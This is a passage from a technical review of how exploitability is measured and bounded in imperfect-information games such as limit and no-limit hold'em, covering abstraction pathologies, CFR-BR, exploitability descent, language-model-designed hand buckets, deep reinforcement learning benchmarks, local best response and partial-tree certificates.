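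More recently, Holeček and Lisý found a similar pattern in a 13-card version of Goofspiel, a game of simultaneous bidding. Programs trained with their method and with a standard one showed no difference in head-to-head win rates, but training exploiters against the two sets gave NashConv estimates of 0.168 and 0.356. This is weaker evidence than the poker results because the estimates are only lower bounds and varied so much between training runs that the two ranges overlap.

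### When a pool is the right test

The two measures often rank programs similarly. If Hyperborean 2009 is excluded, every program in the Cepheus table from 2007 to 2011 improved on the one before it by both measures. Rudolph and colleagues also found similar patterns in exploitability and head-to-head results when they compared learning methods. Many flaws, such as folding good hands, lose money against almost any opponent, so fixing them improves both measures.

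A pool can also show how much a program will win from the opponents it is likely to meet, which exploitability doesn't measure. The organisers of a bankroll event want to know this. In the rock-paper-scissors tournament, uniform play can't be exploited, but it finishes behind more than half the field because it wins nothing from the weak programs. One agent that Lanctot and colleagues trained with a method designed to approach equilibrium was hard to exploit, but it didn't exploit the weak programs and did slightly worse than random play.

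They argue that a good program should have both a high average result and a small worst loss against the pool, and they rank programs by the first minus the second. Weighting the two equally is arbitrary, but the ranking shows that a program can do well on both. Greenberg ranks first, with the highest average (288 points a match) and a loss of only 3.6 to its worst opponent in the pool. One of their own agents, trained partly against the pool and partly against a copy of itself that was learning to exploit it, averaged 258 with a worst loss of 11.

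A pool score is useful only if the pool resembles the real opponents. In one study, the same Cepheus policy won 225 mbb/g from the weakest fifth of human players and 87 from the strongest fifth. Bowling and colleagues let visitors to a website play against Cepheus, then sorted the 821 usernames with at least 500 games into five groups by skill. They used half of each player's games for the sorting and the other half for the results, so that lucky players wouldn't distort the groups.

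The opponents must also stay the same after the test. RussRocker4 would win 172 points a match from opponents drawn at random from its pool. If those opponents could see the results and all switched to the program that beat it most heavily, RussRocker4 would lose 530 points a match.

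## What has exact measurement revealed about the methods that produce policies?

Before 2011, the designers of hold'em programs could compare their methods only by playing matches. Exact exploitability let them measure how each method affected a policy's worst-case loss, and some of the results contradicted their assumptions. The first assumption tested was about abstraction, in which a program solves a smaller version of a game and uses the resulting policy in the full one.

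### When a finer abstraction gives a worse policy

Most of the top entrants in the Annual Computer Poker Competition used abstraction to shrink hold'em. A designer sorts the possible hands into groups called buckets, for example by ranking them by expected strength and dividing the ranking into equal parts. The program has to play all the hands in a bucket the same way. With ten buckets in each betting round, limit hold'em shrinks from 1.38 × 10¹³ information sets to about 57 million, few enough for CFR to get very close to an equilibrium of the smaller game.

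Using more buckets can make a program more exploitable, contrary to what designers expected. Waugh and colleagues (2009) found examples of this, which they called abstraction pathologies, in poker games small enough to measure exactly. According to the summary in *Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games* (Johanson, Bard and colleagues, 2012), splitting the buckets further lets a program represent more policies without losing any, but the equilibrium of the finer game was sometimes much more exploitable in the full game than the equilibrium of the coarser one.

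This happens in a variant of rock-paper-scissors where scissors beating paper is worth 2 points and the other wins are worth 1. In the coarsest abstraction, both players can choose only rock. The resulting policy, always rock, loses 1 point to paper in the full game, so its exploitability is 1. If we add paper to the abstraction, both players always choose paper in equilibrium, because paper beats rock. In the full game, scissors beats that policy for 2 points, so its exploitability is 2. The second abstraction is closer to the full game, but it produces a policy that is twice as exploitable.

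The second abstraction also contains much better policies. A player who mixes rock and paper equally loses at most half a point per game on average against any opponent. The solver does not select this mixture because neither player can play scissors in the simplified game, so guarding against scissors has no benefit there.

In 2011, Johanson and colleagues looked for the same problem in limit hold'em. They solved increasingly large abstractions using four ways of forming buckets, and exploitability fell with size in all four, though with diminishing returns. Two strict refinements, one that split each of five buckets in two and one that split each of six, also gave small improvements. The University of Alberta's competition programs had become steadily less exploitable over four years as their abstractions grew. Pathologies therefore seem to be uncommon in the abstractions that hold'em designers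 used, although no theorem rules them out.

### Overfitting to the simplified game

The same tests showed that, with ordinary hold'em abstractions, exploitability in the full game fell quickly at first and then slowly rose, even though CFR keeps reducing exploitability within the abstract game for as long as it runs. With ten buckets, full-game exploitability reached a low of 277 mbb/g after about 45 minutes on 48 processor cores, then climbed to 305. In another abstraction of the same size, it fell to 241 within the first hour and then climbed to 289.

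Johanson and colleagues compare this to overfitting in machine learning, where a model keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new data. The rock-paper-scissors variant behaves the same way. Suppose a solver limited to rock and paper starts by always playing rock and gradually shifts toward paper.

| Probability of rock | Exploitability in the abstraction | Exploitability in the full game |
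|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/4 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 |

For the first half of the run, the policy loses most to an opponent who plays paper, and the abstraction includes that opponent. After that, it loses most to one who plays scissors, whom the solver cannot account for because the abstraction leaves that opponent out.

If the equilibrium of an abstraction isn't the best policy in it, solving a slightly altered version of the game might give a better one. This had already happened by accident. For a 2008 match against human professionals, the Alberta group built a program called Polaris from several policies, some trained with altered payoffs to make them more aggressive. One was trained with every win counted as 7% larger. The group expected these policies to be a little more exploitable but to win more from weak players. When Johanson and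 colleagues measured them in the real game, all four altered policies were less exploitable than the unaltered policy from an abstraction of the same size. The policy with the 7% bonus was exploitable for 227.5 mbb/g, compared with 235.3 for the unaltered policy.

They then varied the bonus for the winner in a newer abstraction. Exploitability was 267.2 mbb/g with no bonus, 261.2 with a 4% bonus, and 261.4 with a 7% bonus. They call the result surprising and offer only a possible explanation, that the altered payoffs may mask some of the errors that abstraction introduces. The improvement is only about 2%, so the result matters mainly as further evidence that an abstract equilibrium is not the best policy available.

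### Training against an opponent who sees the full game

Waugh and colleagues found that simplifying the game for only one player avoids pathologies. That player's equilibrium policy is then, by definition, the least exploitable policy the abstraction can represent, so refining the abstraction cannot produce a more exploitable one. In the rock-paper-scissors variant, against an opponent with all three moves, a player limited to rock has an exploitability of 1. Allowing paper as well lowers it to 1/2, and allowing all three moves lowers it to 0.

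In limit hold'em, running CFR for an opponent who distinguishes every hand would take about 140 TB of memory. CFR-BR, introduced in a 2012 paper by Johanson and colleagues, avoids this requirement. The simplified player learns with CFR, while the opponent plays a best response to that player's current policy in each iteration. A best response always earns at least as much as any fixed policy, so the opponent never has positive regret. The usual link between regret and exploitability therefore holds, and the simplified player's average policy converges to the least exploitable policy that player can represent.

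When the opponent is a best responder, the player's current policy is also likely to be good. Let v be the best worst-case result that the simplified player can guarantee. No iteration's result can be above v, because the opponent always plays a best response. By the convergence proof, the average result over all iterations is at least v − ε. At most a tenth of the iterations can therefore fall more than 10ε below v, or the average would be lower than v − ε. Stopping at a random iteration thus gives at least a 90% chance of a policy whose worst-case result is within 10ε of v. This removes the need to store the average policy and halves the memory for the simplified player.

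A complete best response in hold'em took 76 processor-days, far too long to repeat in every iteration. CFR-BR therefore deals one random set of public cards per iteration and computes the best response only for the part of the game that follows them. The opponent learns with CFR in the earlier betting rounds. If the best response covers the last two betting rounds, the opponent takes about 1.07 GB on a 48-core machine. This hybrid opponent weakens the guarantee for the current policy, but in the experiments the current policy did about as well as the average policy.

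The team first checked the method on a two-round version of hold'em with 94 million information sets, where they could also run CFR against an unrestricted opponent. Both methods reached the same exploitability, and the team then moved to the full game. The values in this table are in mbb/g, measured in the unsimplified game.

| Game and abstraction | Information sets in the abstraction | CFR, both players simplified | CFR-BR |
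|---|---|---|---|
| Two-round hold'em, 5 buckets | 1,790 | 144 | 81 |
| Two-round hold'em, 570 buckets | 41,000 | 103 | 25 |
| Limit hold'em, 10 buckets | 57 million | 305 | 93 |
| Limit hold'em, 9,000 buckets | 57 million | 289 | 61 |
| Limit hold'em, as in Hyperborean 2011 | 5.8 billion | 104 | 41 |

The abstractions with 10 and 9,000 buckets are the same size because a program using the first stores its hand's bucket from every earlier round, while a program using the second does not.

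In the 10-bucket abstraction, about 70% of the exploitability came from the choice of policy, and the remaining 93 mbb/g came from the buckets. CFR-BR with 57 million information sets also produced a less exploitable policy than CFR with 5.8 billion, so changing the training opponent could reduce exploitability more than the ever larger abstractions designers had been building. A policy with three buckets per round, small enough to fit on a 1.44 MB floppy disk, had an exploitability of 176 mbb/g, and only two of the seven competition programs measured in 2011 were less exploitable.

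CFR-BR also gives a fairer way to compare abstractions. An abstract game can have many equilibria with very different exploitability in the full game, so a comparison based on CFR depends partly on which one the solver finds. CFR-BR finds the least exploitable policy that each abstraction allows. In a comparison of three abstractions that had ten buckets each but sorted hands by different features, the exploitability of the CFR-BR policies ranged from 87 to 107 mbb/g.

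The CFR-BR policies did better in the worst case but worse in ordinary matches. They lost about 17 to 26 mbb/g to the CFR policies from the same abstractions. They also lost more than the CFR policies did to Hyperborean 2011, which used a much larger abstraction. The rock-paper-scissors variant has the same trade-off. The safe mixture of rock and paper includes rock to guard against scissors, so it loses 1/2 a point per game to a player who always chooses paper.

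### Descending exploitability directly

CFR-BR still needs a table with an entry for every information set in the abstraction. *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Sequential Adversarial Games by Exploitability Descent* (Lockhart, Lanctot and colleagues, 2019) applied the same idea to policies that a neural network can represent. In each iteration, the algorithm computes a best response to each player's policy, then adjusts the policy slightly to do better against that best response.

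Suppose the algorithm starts with a policy of always playing paper in the rock-paper-scissors variant, again with only rock and paper available. The best response is scissors. Against scissors, rock wins 1 and paper loses 2, so the algorithm makes rock more likely. Once the probability of rock passes 1/2, the best response changes to paper, and the next adjustment makes rock less likely. If the steps get smaller over time, the policy settles at an even mixture of rock and paper.

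In fictitious play, only the average of the policies converges, and an average of neural networks is awkward to represent, so a method whose current policy converges is more convenient. Lockhart and colleagues proved that when policies are stored as tables, one of the policies their algorithm produces will be close to an equilibrium. In four benchmark games, the tabular version converged about as fast as fictitious play and CFR, and the neural network version did better than the tabular one in two of the four. The algorithm needs an exact best response in every iteration, so it works only in games where exploitability takes little computation to measure.

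### Buckets designed by a language model

Good buckets normally require expert knowledge and special software, such as a program that calculates each hand's chance of winning. In *Abstraction Agent*, Li and Huang (2026) tested whether a language model could replace both. They gave GPT-5.5 a description of the game and asked for several features that matter strategically, with examples of hands that should score 0, 0.5 and 1 on each. In poker, the features included how likely a hand is to improve and how vulnerable it is to being overtaken. The model then scored every hand, and a standard clustering algorithm grouped hands with similar scores.

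The main test used two situations from no-limit hold'em with one public card still to come. Unlike the full game, these are small enough to compute an exact best response. The researchers solved each abstraction with CFR and measured the resulting policy's exploitability in the original situation, as a fraction of the pot. They repeated this ten times for each number of buckets. The baseline grouped hands by expected strength alone.

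| Number of buckets | First situation: model's buckets | First situation: strength only | Second situation: model's buckets | Second situation: strength only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0437 | 0.0335 | 0.1359 | 0.1088 |
| 50 | 0.0142 | 0.0192 | 0.0483 | 0.0592 |
| 100 | 0.0036 | 0.0098 | 0.0102 | 0.0256 |

With 100 buckets, the model's groups reduced exploitability by about 62%, but with 20 they were worse than the baseline. Li and Huang explain that a single measure of strength gains little from extra buckets once it has separated the main tiers of hands, while several features need many buckets to be useful. At 50 buckets, an older method that also considers how much a hand's strength could change with the next card had an exploitability of 0.0053, compared with 0.0254 for the language model. The older method requires an exact hand evaluator, which the language model does not.

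GPT-5.5 was presumably trained on a lot of text about poker. To test whether it was only reproducing known features, the researchers invented a betting game about rovers that cross different kinds of terrain, and gave the model only the rules. Its buckets beat a ranking by expected distance at every number of buckets tested, by 8% with 5 buckets and 34% with 30. The differences from a baseline that also used the variation in distance were within the margin of error. Two smaller models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-32B, produced worse poker buckets than the simple strength ranking.

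Li and Huang simplified the game for both players, so their scores depend on both the quality of the buckets and which policy CFR found within them. CFR-BR was designed to separate these two effects, and running it on the same buckets would do so.

### Seven learning algorithms under one exact test

Deep reinforcement learning avoids hand-made buckets. A neural network plays many games, often against itself, and learns from the results which actions to choose. The simplest approach is a policy-gradient method, which makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected. Researchers widely believed that such methods fail in self-play in games with hidden information, because each improvement leads to a counter-strategy and the policies can cycle. They therefore developed specialised algorithms based on methods proven to converge.

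Rudolph and colleagues suspected that the generic methods had never had a fair test. Most earlier papers reported exact exploitability only in tiny games such as Leduc hold'em, which has 936 information sets when the suits are kept distinct. In such games, a learner meets the same few situations repeatedly, and success depends on getting the action probabilities exactly right. For larger games, the papers reported match results instead, often against different opponents in each paper.

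The researchers therefore chose five games that are large enough to be a challenge for a neural network but small enough to score exactly.

| Game | States | Information sets | Value for the first player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's dice, two five-sided dice each | 236 million | 15.7 million | 0.018 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 19.9 billion | 6.0 million | 0.667 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 27.1 billion | 23.3 million | 0.550 |
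| 3×3 dark Hex | 19.1 billion | 6.1 million | 1.000 |
| Abrupt 3×3 dark Hex | 29.3 billion | 27.3 million | 0.384 |

In the four board games, players do not see each other's moves. A player who tries an occupied cell must choose another in the ordinary versions and loses the turn in the "abrupt" versions.

### How the scoring fits on one machine

The exp-a-spiel library uses the sequence form, which for these games is roughly a thousandth the size of the game tree. It writes both policies in that form and multiplies each by the payoff table to get the other player's payoff for every sequence. The table would take too much memory to store, so the library generates each entry as needed and then discards it.

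This is the slow step. In the board games, each player has nine possible first moves, and the program divides the resulting 81 openings among processor threads. It then finds the best responses from the payoffs in a single pass through the information sets. For liar's dice, the program saves further time by walking the public tree.

On a 24-core machine, exp-a-spiel calculated a best response in 11 seconds for liar's dice, 27 seconds for each version of phantom tic-tac-toe and 47 seconds for each version of dark Hex. OpenSpiel's general routine ran out of memory on all five games, even with 256 GB. On a smaller version of liar's dice with four-sided dice, OpenSpiel took 527 seconds and exp-a-spiel took 0.45 seconds.

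### Design and results

The test covered four specialised algorithms and three generic ones:

- NFSP is a neural version of fictitious play, with approximate best responses.
- PSRO keeps a growing list of policies. It finds an equilibrium of the game in which each player picks a policy from the list, then trains a new policy against that equilibrium and adds it.
- ESCHER trains neural networks to estimate the regrets that CFR would calculate.
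- R-NaD, the method behind DeepMind's Stratego program, penalises a policy for moving away from a reference policy and updates the reference from time to time.
- PPO, PPG and MMD (magnetic mirror descent) are generic policy-gradient methods.

MMD's update rule illustrates what the generic methods have in common. If q(a) is the estimated value of an action, the next policy π is the one that maximises

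E[q(a)] − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, πₜ)

KL measures how far apart two policies are. The first term rewards actions with high values. The second keeps the policy close to a fixed policy ρ, usually uniform, which stops it from becoming too predictable. The third keeps it close to the current policy πₜ, which prevents large jumps. PPO and PPG achieve the same three aims in somewhat different ways.

Each algorithm's results depend strongly on settings such as its learning rate, so Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings for each algorithm in each game, with three training runs per combination. They then trained the five best combinations ten more times each from new random starting points, so that a lucky first run could not inflate the final score. The first stage took 5,250 runs and the second 1,750, for a total of 7,000 runs and over 345,000 processor-hours. Every run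 lasted 10 million steps and used a network of the same size.

None of the specialised algorithms outperformed the generic ones in any of the five games. PPO, PPG and MMD performed about equally well. NFSP and R-NaD sometimes matched or came close to them but usually did worse, and ESCHER was never competitive.

PSRO did poorly except in ordinary dark Hex, where several of its settings found an exact equilibrium on only some runs. That game is unusual because the first player has a deterministic policy that always wins. Rudolph and colleagues verified this policy by calculating its result against a uniformly random opponent. Random play can produce every possible line, so a policy that is certain to beat it will beat every opponent. The second player's policy can't add to exploitability in this game, so an algorithm only has to find one winning policy for the first player and never has to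 mix actions. This may explain why PSRO sometimes succeeded there.

The researchers also played the best policies from each algorithm against each other, with players alternating positions. The table gives MMD's average result per game, from −1 (always losing) to 1 (always winning).

| Game | PPO | PPG | NFSP | ESCHER | PSRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's dice | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
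| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 3×3 dark Hex | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Abrupt 3×3 dark Hex | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

R-NaD came close to the generic methods in some of these matches and did worse in others.

The entropy coefficient explains much of PPO's poor reputation in such games. This setting controls how strongly training rewards a policy for spreading its probability over several actions. Values between 0.05 and 0.2 gave the best average results, but seven popular software libraries set it between 0 and 0.01 by default, which suits single-player problems where the policy doesn't need to be unpredictable. Anyone who ran PPO with these defaults would have got an exploitable policy and might have blamed the algorithm.

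### How far the result reaches

Rudolph and colleagues predicted that the specialised algorithms would lose, and they also tuned them. To address this possible source of bias, they published every run and all their code, and took the algorithms from existing software where they could. They also tested PSRO again with much longer training for each new policy, up to 160,000 games instead of 8,000, but it did worse. In abrupt dark Hex, for example, the best tenth of its settings had reached an exploitability of 0.75 or lower, and with longer training that figure rose to 0.93.

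The paper does not claim that generic methods are better in general. Four of its five games are much alike. It tested only one algorithm from each specialised family, although dozens of variants exist, especially of PSRO. Good settings may also lie outside the range it searched. Early experiments suggested that all the algorithms keep improving after 10 million steps, so a slower one might catch up. The results strongly support comparing any newly proposed specialised algorithm with a well-tuned PPO, but they are weaker evidence of which algorithm would win in a very different game.

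All seven algorithms also remained far from equilibrium by the standards of table-based methods. In a check run, MMD's estimated exploitability in phantom tic-tac-toe was about 0.14. Discounted CFR, a table-based variant of CFR, reached 0.0004 after 512 iterations. Any game small enough to score this way is also small enough for a table. Researchers test neural networks on such games to learn which ones to trust in games too large for a table.

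### Exact scores as a diagnostic

Two other researchers, Holeček and Lisý, have already used the library to evaluate NashDreamer, which learns a model of the game's rules from experience and then trains its policies mostly on games simulated with that model. They wanted to use fewer real games because real interactions are expensive in applications such as cyber defence. The model receives both players' actions during training, because otherwise it could not separate the effects of the rules from the effects of the opponent's habits.

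The NashDreamer experiments measured exact NashConv in a five-card version of Goofspiel, in Leduc hold'em and in phantom tic-tac-toe, with ten training runs for each method. In phantom tic-tac-toe, R-NaD inside NashDreamer matched the final result of R-NaD alone with about a quarter as many real interactions. It also needed far fewer in Goofspiel, where both ended at about the same level. MMD gained less from NashDreamer because in the small games it had nearly converged before the imagined games began.

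In Leduc, NashDreamer with its standard settings did worse than R-NaD alone. The poor score led the researchers to inspect the learned model, and they found that it had not properly learned the deal and could not clearly separate the private cards the players might have. Reducing the weight of two terms in the training objective brought the results close to those of R-NaD with a memory of past games, but the model still sometimes dealt both players the same card. The researchers traced the problem to the training objective, which can favour a model that ignores random events with many possible outcomes, such as the shuffling of a deck.

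An exact score can also expose a weakness in a system that does well by its own measure of success. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* used Gemini 3.5 Flash to write and repeatedly revise programs that choose moves by simulating possible continuations. The system selected programs only by their match results. The researchers measured exploitability separately, adding the evolved components one at a time.

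The evolved search procedure on its own lowered exploitability in Kuhn poker, Leduc hold'em and liar's dice. In Leduc, it did better with 100 simulations per move than a standard search procedure did with 1,000, and in Kuhn poker it needed only 50. Adding evolved estimates of good moves and positions gave the lowest exploitability in Leduc, 0.91. Also adding the card-guessing component raised it to 1.21.

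Folding is a useful baseline for these numbers, as it was in hold'em. Each player in Leduc antes one chip, so a player who checks whenever possible and folds to every bet has an exploitability of exactly 1. The best version of the evolved program was only slightly less exploitable than that, and the complete version was more exploitable.

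## What can be bounded when the game is too large for an exact answer?

No-limit hold'em has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, and Go, where the players see everything, has about 10¹⁷⁰, according to *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017). The speedups that made it feasible to measure exploitability in limit hold'em make no practical difference in games this large.

A policy can also be too slow to measure exactly. DeepStack, the no-limit program that the paper presents, won 492 mbb/g from professional players over 44,852 games without storing a complete policy. For each action, it solves a small part of the game around the current situation, chooses an action and discards the solution. The same situation always produces the same probabilities, so DeepStack has a fixed policy with a definite exploitability. But it takes about three seconds per action, and at that speed one machine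 would get through only ten million decisions a year. PsOpti4 was too slow to measure even in limit hold'em, a game small enough for an exact answer.

Sometimes nobody has the full rules either. *Finding and Certifying (Near-)Optimal Strategies in Black-Box Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2020) considers war games and financial simulations that are available only as simulators. A researcher can play such a game but can't look up the probabilities of its chance events, which the exact calculation needs.

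### What an exploiter's result proves

Like the results of the opponent pools described earlier, an exploiter's average winnings are a lower bound on exploitability, provided it alternates positions. The bound is usually much tighter than a pool's because the exploiter is designed to beat one particular policy. It holds whether the exploiter is a simple rule, a search procedure or a neural network trained by reinforcement learning.

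Luck makes match results uncertain, so the safe figure to report as a lower bound on exploitability is the bottom of the confidence interval, not the average. In DeepStack's 3,000-game matches against professionals, the 95% margins of error on the raw results ranged from 575 to 1,019 mbb/g. A statistical method that corrects for lucky cards cut the standard deviation by 85%.

The final measurement should also use fresh games. If someone tries 20 exploiters that only break even and calculates a 95% confidence interval for each, there is about a 40% chance that at least one interval will lie entirely above zero. Choosing the best exploiter on one set of games and measuring it on another avoids this problem.

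An exploiter that wins little or nothing doesn't prove that a policy is hard to exploit, because a better exploiter might win more. For example, a player who folds to every bet but otherwise checks loses 750 mbb/g to a best response, but an exploiter that never bets wins only 250 mbb/g from this player. It collects the small blind in half the games, and in the other half both players check to the end and break even on average.

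An upper bound has to cover every possible opponent, so no number of matches can establish one. The rules alone give a crude upper bound. In the competition version of no-limit hold'em, each player starts every game with 200 big blinds, so nobody can lose more than 200,000 mbb/g.

### Local best response

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced an exploiter called local best response (LBR). It needs no training, but it must be able to ask for the program's action probabilities with any hand. It plays each game as follows:

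1. At the start, it gives equal probability to every hand the opponent could have, leaving out those that contain its own cards.
2. After each of the opponent's actions, it multiplies the probability of each hand by the probability that the opponent's policy takes that action with that hand. It then rescales the results to add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule, and the result is exact because the policy is known.
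3. On its own turn, it calculates the value of each action it is considering. It allows for the opponent folding immediately, but otherwise assumes that both players check or call until the end.
4. It takes the action with the highest value, or folds if none is above zero.

Let P be the chips in the pot, c the amount needed to call, and w the probability of winning at the showdown. Folding counts as 0, and calling is worth

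wP − (1 − w)c

For a raise of a, let f be the probability that the opponent folds and w′ the probability of beating the hands that don't fold. The raise is worth

fP + (1 − f) [w′(P + a) − (1 − w′)(c + a)]

Suppose the last card is on the table, the pot is 10, and the opponent is equally likely to have a weak hand, which LBR beats, or a strong one, which it doesn't. The opponent's policy always checks weak hands and checks strong ones a quarter of the time. After a check, the weights are 1/2 and 1/8, so the opponent has a weak hand with probability 4/5. Checking back is worth 4/5 × 10 = 8. If the policy would fold half its weak hands to a bet of 10 and call with everything else, it folds with probability f = 2/5, and LBR wins with probability w′ = 2/3 when called. Betting is worth 4 + 3/5 × (40/3 − 10/3) = 10, so LBR bets.

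The lower bound is valid even though the assumption that betting will stop is usually false, because LBR uses the assumption only to choose its actions. It then plays real games, in which the opponent can bet as usual, and its average winnings are the bound.

LBR can also measure programs that compute their policies during play, because it only queries situations that arise in its own games. If such a program solves for all its possible hands at once, testing n bet sizes takes about n + 1 times as much computation as an ordinary game.

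Lisý and Bowling first tested LBR against a player who always calls. A best response to this player waits for the last card, then bets its whole stack of 200 big blinds with the better half of its hands. It wins about three-quarters of those bets, for an average of 1/2 × (3/4 − 1/4) × 200 = 50 big blinds per game. When LBR could make pot-sized and all-in bets in every round, it won only 34 big blinds per game, because it went all-in as soon as it was the favourite and some of those hands later fell behind. When it had to wait until the last two rounds to bet, it won 49.

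### Results against competition programs

The main test covered two versions of the University of Alberta's Hyperborean, as well as Slumbot and Act1, which finished second and third in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition. All four programs merge similar hands and consider only a few bet sizes. A fifth program, Full Cards, distinguishes every hand but considers only folding, calling, betting the size of the pot and going all-in, and it plays with 100 big blinds instead of 200. The table shows LBR's winnings in mbb/g, with 95% margins of error between 37 and 152.

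| LBR's options | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot | Act1 | Full Cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bets, may fold in any round | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 | −424 |
| No bets, may fold in the last two rounds | 1,006 | 608 | 496 | 390 | −819 |
| Pot-sized or all-in bets in the last two rounds | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| 56 bet sizes in any round | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 | 1,607 |
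| 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

The best setting against each of the four competition programs won more than 3,180 mbb/g, even at the lower end of the confidence interval. The programs would have lost less than a quarter as much by folding every hand. In the competition itself, every match between two of the top three programs ended with a margin of less than 24 mbb/g.

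The lower bound for a single program can vary widely with the options LBR is given. Slumbot's is 496 with one set and 4,020 with another. More options did not always help. LBR won less from Slumbot with 56 bet sizes than with two, and less again when it could use all 56 from the first round. Because LBR looks only one action ahead, it may take a small profit immediately and miss a larger one later. For example, an early bet can make the opponent fold before they have put much money in the pot.

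All of these figures are valid lower bounds, so the highest one is the most informative. Comparing programs by their lower bounds is riskier, because the program with the higher bound may not be the more exploitable one. Moravčík and colleagues conclude from LBR's results that Act1 is about 1,300 mbb/g less exploitable than Slumbot, though the two were almost even in direct play. But with 56 bet sizes in every round, LBR won more than three times as much from Act1 as from Slumbot.

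The experiments give firmer evidence about where the weaknesses come from. When LBR used only the bet sizes in Hyperborean 2014's own abstraction, it won 4,789 mbb/g, about the same as with 56 sizes. Hyperborean never faced an unfamiliar bet size in those games, so its losses came from merging hands.

By contrast, a full best response limited to the same few bet sizes as Full Cards wins only 90 mbb/g against it. LBR loses 536 mbb/g in that setting, so it fails to detect even this small weakness. But when LBR uses other bet sizes, Full Cards has to treat each bet as one of its own sizes, and Full Cards loses up to 2,403 mbb/g.

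### DeepStack's undetected weaknesses

DeepStack doesn't merge hands when choosing its actions or need to convert an opponent's bet to a familiar size. Moravčík and colleagues tested it against four versions of LBR, and it beat all four. LBR lost 428 mbb/g with no bets, 383 with pot-sized and all-in bets in the last two rounds, and 775 with 56 bet sizes in those rounds. The fourth version used the 56 sizes on the flop, where DeepStack depends most on a neural network's estimates, and lost 602.

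These results are good evidence that DeepStack lacks the large flaws that LBR found in the older programs. But they don't narrow the proven range for its exploitability, because all four lower bounds are negative and exploitability can't be less than zero. The range still runs from zero, which is perfect play, to the trivial upper bound of 200,000 mbb/g, which is losing every chip in every game.

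### Looking further ahead

LBR's assumption that betting will stop makes sense only in poker. Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021) replaced it with a value function in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*. This function, often a neural network, estimates what each private holding would be worth if both players played optimally from that point on. Programs like DeepStack already use such functions to avoid searching to the end of the game.

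The exploiter searches a fixed number of actions ahead for the best reply to the policy being tested, using the value function for the payoffs where the search stops. After acting, it keeps its earlier choices fixed and searches the next part of the game in the same way. Each game needs only one value function, because the function doesn't depend on the policy being tested.

With an exact value function, this exploiter always earns at least the game value. It could follow an equilibrium policy within the search, which would guarantee the game value, so the best reply it finds must earn at least as much. Later searches cannot make the result worse. With an approximate value function, the guarantee weakens by an amount that depends on the function's errors.

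LBR has no such guarantee. In Leduc hold'em, it could no longer profit against a policy from 34 iterations of CFR, and it did worse against policies from longer runs. But the guarantee only rules out a negative result. The exploiter can still gain nothing against a policy that a full best response would beat heavily, because it assumes the opponent makes no mistakes beyond the part of the game it searches.

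Against uniformly random play in Leduc, the search earned 74.4% of a best response's gain when it looked one action ahead, 96% when it looked three ahead, and 97.1% when it looked five ahead. Looking further ahead can also reduce its winnings, because a deeper search may exploit a small early mistake in a way that leads the game away from a much larger mistake later.

Milec and colleagues also tested it in full no-limit hold'em, against a newer version of Slumbot than the one in the table. It won 1,774 ± 137 mbb/g, so Slumbot's exploitability was at least about 1,637 mbb/g, more than twice what a player loses by always folding. LBR won 1,388 ± 150, and an exploiter trained by reinforcement learning won 1,259. All three could bet only the size of the pot or all-in. LBR had won 4,020 against the 2016 version, but the drop doesn't show how much Slumbot had improved. LBR may have been less suited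 to the new version, since waiting until the last two rounds no longer helped it.

### Upper bounds from theory

The link between regret and exploitability gives an upper bound without a best-response calculation, but the bound is usually far too loose, as it was for Cepheus. Zhang and Sandholm (2020), in *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games*, note that the guarantees for methods that sample the game are meaningless until the algorithm has visited at least as many information sets as the game contains. Guarantees for policies from abstractions require a known limit on how far the abstraction differs from the real game, and the methods don't scale to no-limit hold'em.

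DeepStack has a theorem of its own. If its value function has an error below ε and each solution uses T iterations of CFR, its exploitability is below

k₁ε + k₂/√T

where k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. This shows that better estimates and more computation would eventually bring the policy close to equilibrium. However, the proof assumes that DeepStack considers every legal action. To play at human speed, the actual program considers only a few bet sizes, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

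### Certificates that cover part of the tree

A certificate proves an upper bound using only part of the game tree. Zhang and Sandholm cut off the unexplored branches and replace each with the lowest and highest payoffs it could contain. They then calculate two results for a profile (π₁, π₂), both from the first player's side:

- α is what π₁ earns against its worst opponent if every missing branch has its lowest payoff.
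- β is what a best response earns against π₂ if every missing branch has its highest payoff.

The true worst case for π₁ can't be below α, and the true best response to π₂ can't earn more than β, so

NashConv ≤ β − α

For example, if α is −0.02 and β is 0.10, NashConv is at most 0.12 and exploitability is at most 0.06. Anyone can check the certificate in time proportional to the size of the explored part of the game.

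The bound can reach zero while much of the tree is still unexplored. A best-response calculation changes one player's policy and keeps the other fixed, so branches that require both players to depart from their policies don't matter. In Kuhn poker, suppose the first player never bets and the second always folds the jack to a bet. The branch where the first player bets and the second calls with the jack can't affect either best response.

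To find a certificate, Zhang and Sandholm start with only the root of the tree. They solve the explored part twice, once with the highest payoffs for the unexplored branches and once with the lowest. They then explore the branches that play would reach if each player used the policy from the version more favourable to them, and repeat until no such branches remain.

This method produced exact equilibria in all 13 test games. It explored 1.1% of a version of Goofspiel without hidden information, and 21.7% of one with 8.5 million nodes and prizes in random order. It also solved a form of Leduc hold'em with unlimited raises, whose game tree is infinite, without exploring more than 12 raises in a row.

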